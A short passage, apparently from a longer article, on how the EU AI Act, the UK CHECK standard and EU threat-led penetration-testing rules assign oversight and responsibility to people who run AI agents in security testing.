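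The Act may apply to AI that monitors supervisors before it applies to the agents they supervise. It classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a company that used AI to score how carefully its testers review requests might have to have people oversee the scoring.

Professional rules hold named people responsible. Under the UK's CHECK standard, the team leader is responsible for the whole team's actions, which presumably include whatever its software does. When a large financial firm hires outside testers for a threat-led penetration test, which imitates a real attack, EU rules require a manager and at least two other testers, all with several years' experience. Neither set of rules limits how many agents those people may run.
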